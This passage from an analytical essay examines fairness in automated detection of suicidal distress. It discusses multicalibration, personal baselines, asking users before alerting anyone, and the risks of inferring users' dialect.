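### Calibration within many overlapping groups

Calibration for a few large groups is a weak guarantee. A detector could give every member of a community the community's average risk, and its scores would be perfectly calibrated for that community but useless for telling which members are at higher risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a long list of groups that may overlap.

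The company chooses a tolerance, α. Scores are calibrated for a group if, among members with a given score, the average true risk is within α of that score, with exceptions for up to a fraction α of the group. Scores are multicalibrated if they are calibrated for every group on the list.

The correction algorithm works as follows:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%.
2. Divide the scale into narrow bands, such as 0–5% and 5–10%.
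3. For each group and each band, find the group's members whose scores fall in the band. Skip the band if it contains too few of them.
4. Compare their average score with the share who are really at risk, estimated from labeled examples.
5. If the gap is too large, shift all their scores by the gap, keeping them between 0% and 100%.
6. Repeat until no group has a band that needs correcting, then give everyone in a band the band's average score.

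For example, suppose 500 messages from people who swear heavily score about 20%, but only 50 of the writers are at risk. The algorithm lowers all 500 scores by 10 points. If teenagers with scores around 10% then have a true risk of 14%, it raises their scores by 4 points. Some of those teenagers also swear heavily, so the second correction may partly undo the first, and the algorithm has to check again. The corrections eventually stop, because each one brings the scores closer to the true risks by at least a minimum amount.

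A company can also use this approach to correct an existing detector. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the correction does almost no harm to accuracy, measured by squared error, and that large changes to the scores improve it. The groups can be defined by features of the messages, such as containing both swearing and "lol," or being long and unpunctuated, and need not depend on race or dialect.

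The paper is theoretical, and applying multicalibration to distress detection would be difficult because real cases are rare. With a base rate of 0.15%, a tolerance of 1 percentage point is meaningless, since a detector that scored everyone at zero would pass. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 percentage points would multiply the paper's upper limit on the number of labeled examples needed by about 300,000. Such limits usually far exceed what is needed in practice, but a tighter tolerance would still require more examples. A company could reduce the number needed by correcting scores only for messages selected by a first-stage classifier, where real cases are more common.

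Multicalibration also cannot correct biased labels. If annotators mistook sincere messages in AAE for jokes, the algorithm would adjust the scores to match their incorrect labels.

Even with perfect labels, calibrated scores can leave one community with far more missed cases. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that selects the highest scores picks too few of their members. Suppose two communities each have 1,000 people, 50 of them at risk:

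| | 100 highest-scoring people | Other 900 people |
|---|---|---|
| First community | Score 40%; 40 at risk | Score about 1%; 10 at risk |
| Second community | Score 20%; 20 at risk | Score about 3%; 30 at risk |

Every score is accurate, but at a 30% threshold the detector catches 40 people in the first community and none in the second. Correcting this requires better evidence about the second community, such as signs of distress that the detector has not learned. The depression models that worked poorly on Black participants' Facebook posts may have had this problem.

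### A personal baseline

A detector could compare a user's score with that user's own past scores instead of with a group's. It would record the user's typical score and how much it normally varies, and flag days when the score is far above normal. The invented examples below compare a fixed threshold of 0.40 with a rule that flags scores at least three standard deviations above the user's average.

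| User | Average score | Standard deviation | Today | Fixed threshold | Personal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swears habitually | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.47 | Flag | No flag |
| Usually calm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | No flag | Flag |
| Always in distress | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.72 | Flag | No flag |

The personal baseline avoids flagging habitual swearers every day and still detects a sudden change in a calm user. But it misses someone who is always in distress, because their usual scores already reflect that distress. A fixed backup threshold of 0.60 would catch this user, but it would also flag someone who scores 0.65 every day just from swearing, since scores alone cannot distinguish constant distress from a habit of speech.

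The detector can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose it compares each day with the previous 30, and a user's distress score rises by 0.005 a day. Each day's score would be only about 0.08 above the recent average. If the user's scores normally have a standard deviation of 0.05, that increase is below a threshold of two standard deviations, so the score could rise by 0.50 over 100 days without being flagged.

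Personal baselines would also produce false alarms. If daily scores followed a bell curve and each day were independent, a stable user's score would be more than three standard deviations above their average on about one day in 740. Over a year of daily use, about four in ten stable users would get at least one false alarm. A real change might also have a harmless cause, such as new friends who swear more.

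Teams tested part of this idea in the CLPsych 2022 shared task, a competition for researchers who study language and mental health. They looked for sudden switches and gradual escalations of mood in people's posting histories, but the task did not compare error rates by dialect. Mercer and colleagues' suggestion that ambulance crews watch for heavier use of dark humor is based on the same idea, but it has not been tested.

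A long message history also does not guarantee a good understanding of the person. The adolescents in the study by Ding and colleagues donated about 2.4 million messages, yet the models' predictions could be close to their questionnaire scores on average and still fail to show who had greater difficulties. A baseline also does not help with new accounts, and building one requires a company to keep a lasting record of each user's apparent moods.

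### A question before an alert

Unlike most detectors, a chatbot can ask the user plainly whether they are thinking about suicide before anyone contacts a parent or the police. A false alarm would then be a brief annoyance for most users, and detection would depend less on interpreting a joke or dialect correctly.

Asking people about suicide seems to be safe. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among the people asked. Human researchers asked the questions in those studies, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots.

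A denial of suicidal thoughts is weak evidence that a person is safe. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that 59% of people who later died by suicide had expressed no suicidal thoughts when assessed, compared with 86% of people who did not die by suicide. Dividing 59% by 86% gives about 0.69, so the absence of expressed suicidal thoughts reduces the odds of a later suicide by only about a third. Some of those who died had probably told the truth at the time, since suicidal thoughts can begin after an assessment.

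A rule that cancels every alert after a denial could therefore be dangerous. Suppose a detector has flagged 135 people who are at risk and 1,000 who are not, and has missed another 15 who are at risk. When the chatbot asks, 60% of those at risk and 5% of the others say yes (these percentages are invented).

| | Alert after every flag | Alert only after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk who prompt an alert | 135 | 81 |
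| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 |
| People at risk without an alert | 15 | 69 |
| Precision | 12% | 62% |

The question prevents 95% of the false alarms but leaves 54 more people without an alert. People who say no after being flagged still have a risk of about 5%, roughly 36 times the base rate. If someone says no, the chatbot might reasonably continue the conversation and offer a helpline number without a call to the police.

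A person's claim to be joking deserves more trust if it explains the joke and nothing else points to danger. A teenager who typed "kms" over a slow website and says the page has finally loaded has given a complete explanation. The claim is also believable from the nurse who joked about napping in the morgue. But if the person who joked about no longer saving for retirement had earlier expressed hopelessness or mentioned a suicide attempt, "just kidding" should count for little.

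A user's denial of distress is also less reliable if admitting it would have unwelcome consequences. A teenager who knows that answering yes will alert a parent has a reason to say no even when the true answer is yes. A company could ask about distress before telling the user that the answer might trigger an alert, but users who later found out might stop answering honestly.

Follow-up questions would not remove all differences between communities. The software would still have to interpret the reply, and someone who jokes about suicide may answer with another joke. If the detector raises twice as many false alarms in one community, people there will face twice as many unnecessary questions. Current chatbots may also fail to ask, as the models that Tan and colleagues tested often failed to.

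Answers can also help determine how strong the response should be. Krishnan and colleagues link each of their four levels of severity to a response, from making resources available to emergency care. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.86, but its F1 averaged only 0.40 across all four because it assigned the most severe level too often. A language model given a psychiatrist's definitions of the levels averaged 0.56, though it probably helped that the same psychiatrist labeled the posts. The model still put many posts at the wrong level, and asking about plans or intent might correct some of those errors.

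### Inferring a user's dialect

To use separate thresholds, a company has to know how its users speak. Most users never state their dialect, so the software would have to infer it from their messages, and inferring dialect can amount to inferring race or class. The AAE score that Dorn and colleagues used, for example, tended to be higher in neighborhoods with more Black residents. A company that stored such scores alongside distress flags would have a record of which users were probably Black and possibly suicidal.

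The inference would also often be wrong, because dialect doesn't reliably indicate an individual's race. Dorn and colleagues note that queer communities, for example, have adopted some features of AAE. Social class would be even harder to infer. People also change how they write depending on the audience. Gong and colleagues detected little AAE in Black people's messages to a crisis service, so a threshold based on the dialect of a single message would seldom apply to them.

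Another objection is that if a company used a higher threshold for AAE, a Black user could get no help at a score that would have triggered an alert for a white user. The company might intend to spare Black users false alarms, but the different threshold would be hard to defend after a death. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that singling out groups by sensitive traits can be illegal in some contexts.

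Telling human reviewers about a user's likely background also carries a risk. Garg and colleagues note that such information can help annotators understand a harmless remark, but it can trigger their prejudices too. A reviewer deciding whether to alert a parent could react either way.

The strongest reply is that ignoring dialect does not make a detector neutral. The scoring rules in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof use information about a person other than their group, and they can still treat groups unequally. A company that collects no information about dialect avoids one kind of discrimination but cannot find out whether its detector already causes another.

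A company could measure bias without inferring every user's dialect. It could pay volunteers to describe their own speech and share messages, and use those messages only to test the detector. If the test revealed a gap between dialects, the company could improve the labels or add a follow-up question for everyone, without recording any other user's race, class or dialect. Separate thresholds for each dialect are harder to justify because the company would have to infer a user's dialect every time the detector ran.

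Volunteers would not solve the problem for small speech communities. Detecting even a large gap in missed cases takes about 200 at-risk people from each community, and a small town or minority dialect may not have that many who are willing to share their messages. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. For a small community, the company would need to find such reviewers, and it could ask users which language or dialect they prefer instead of guessing.
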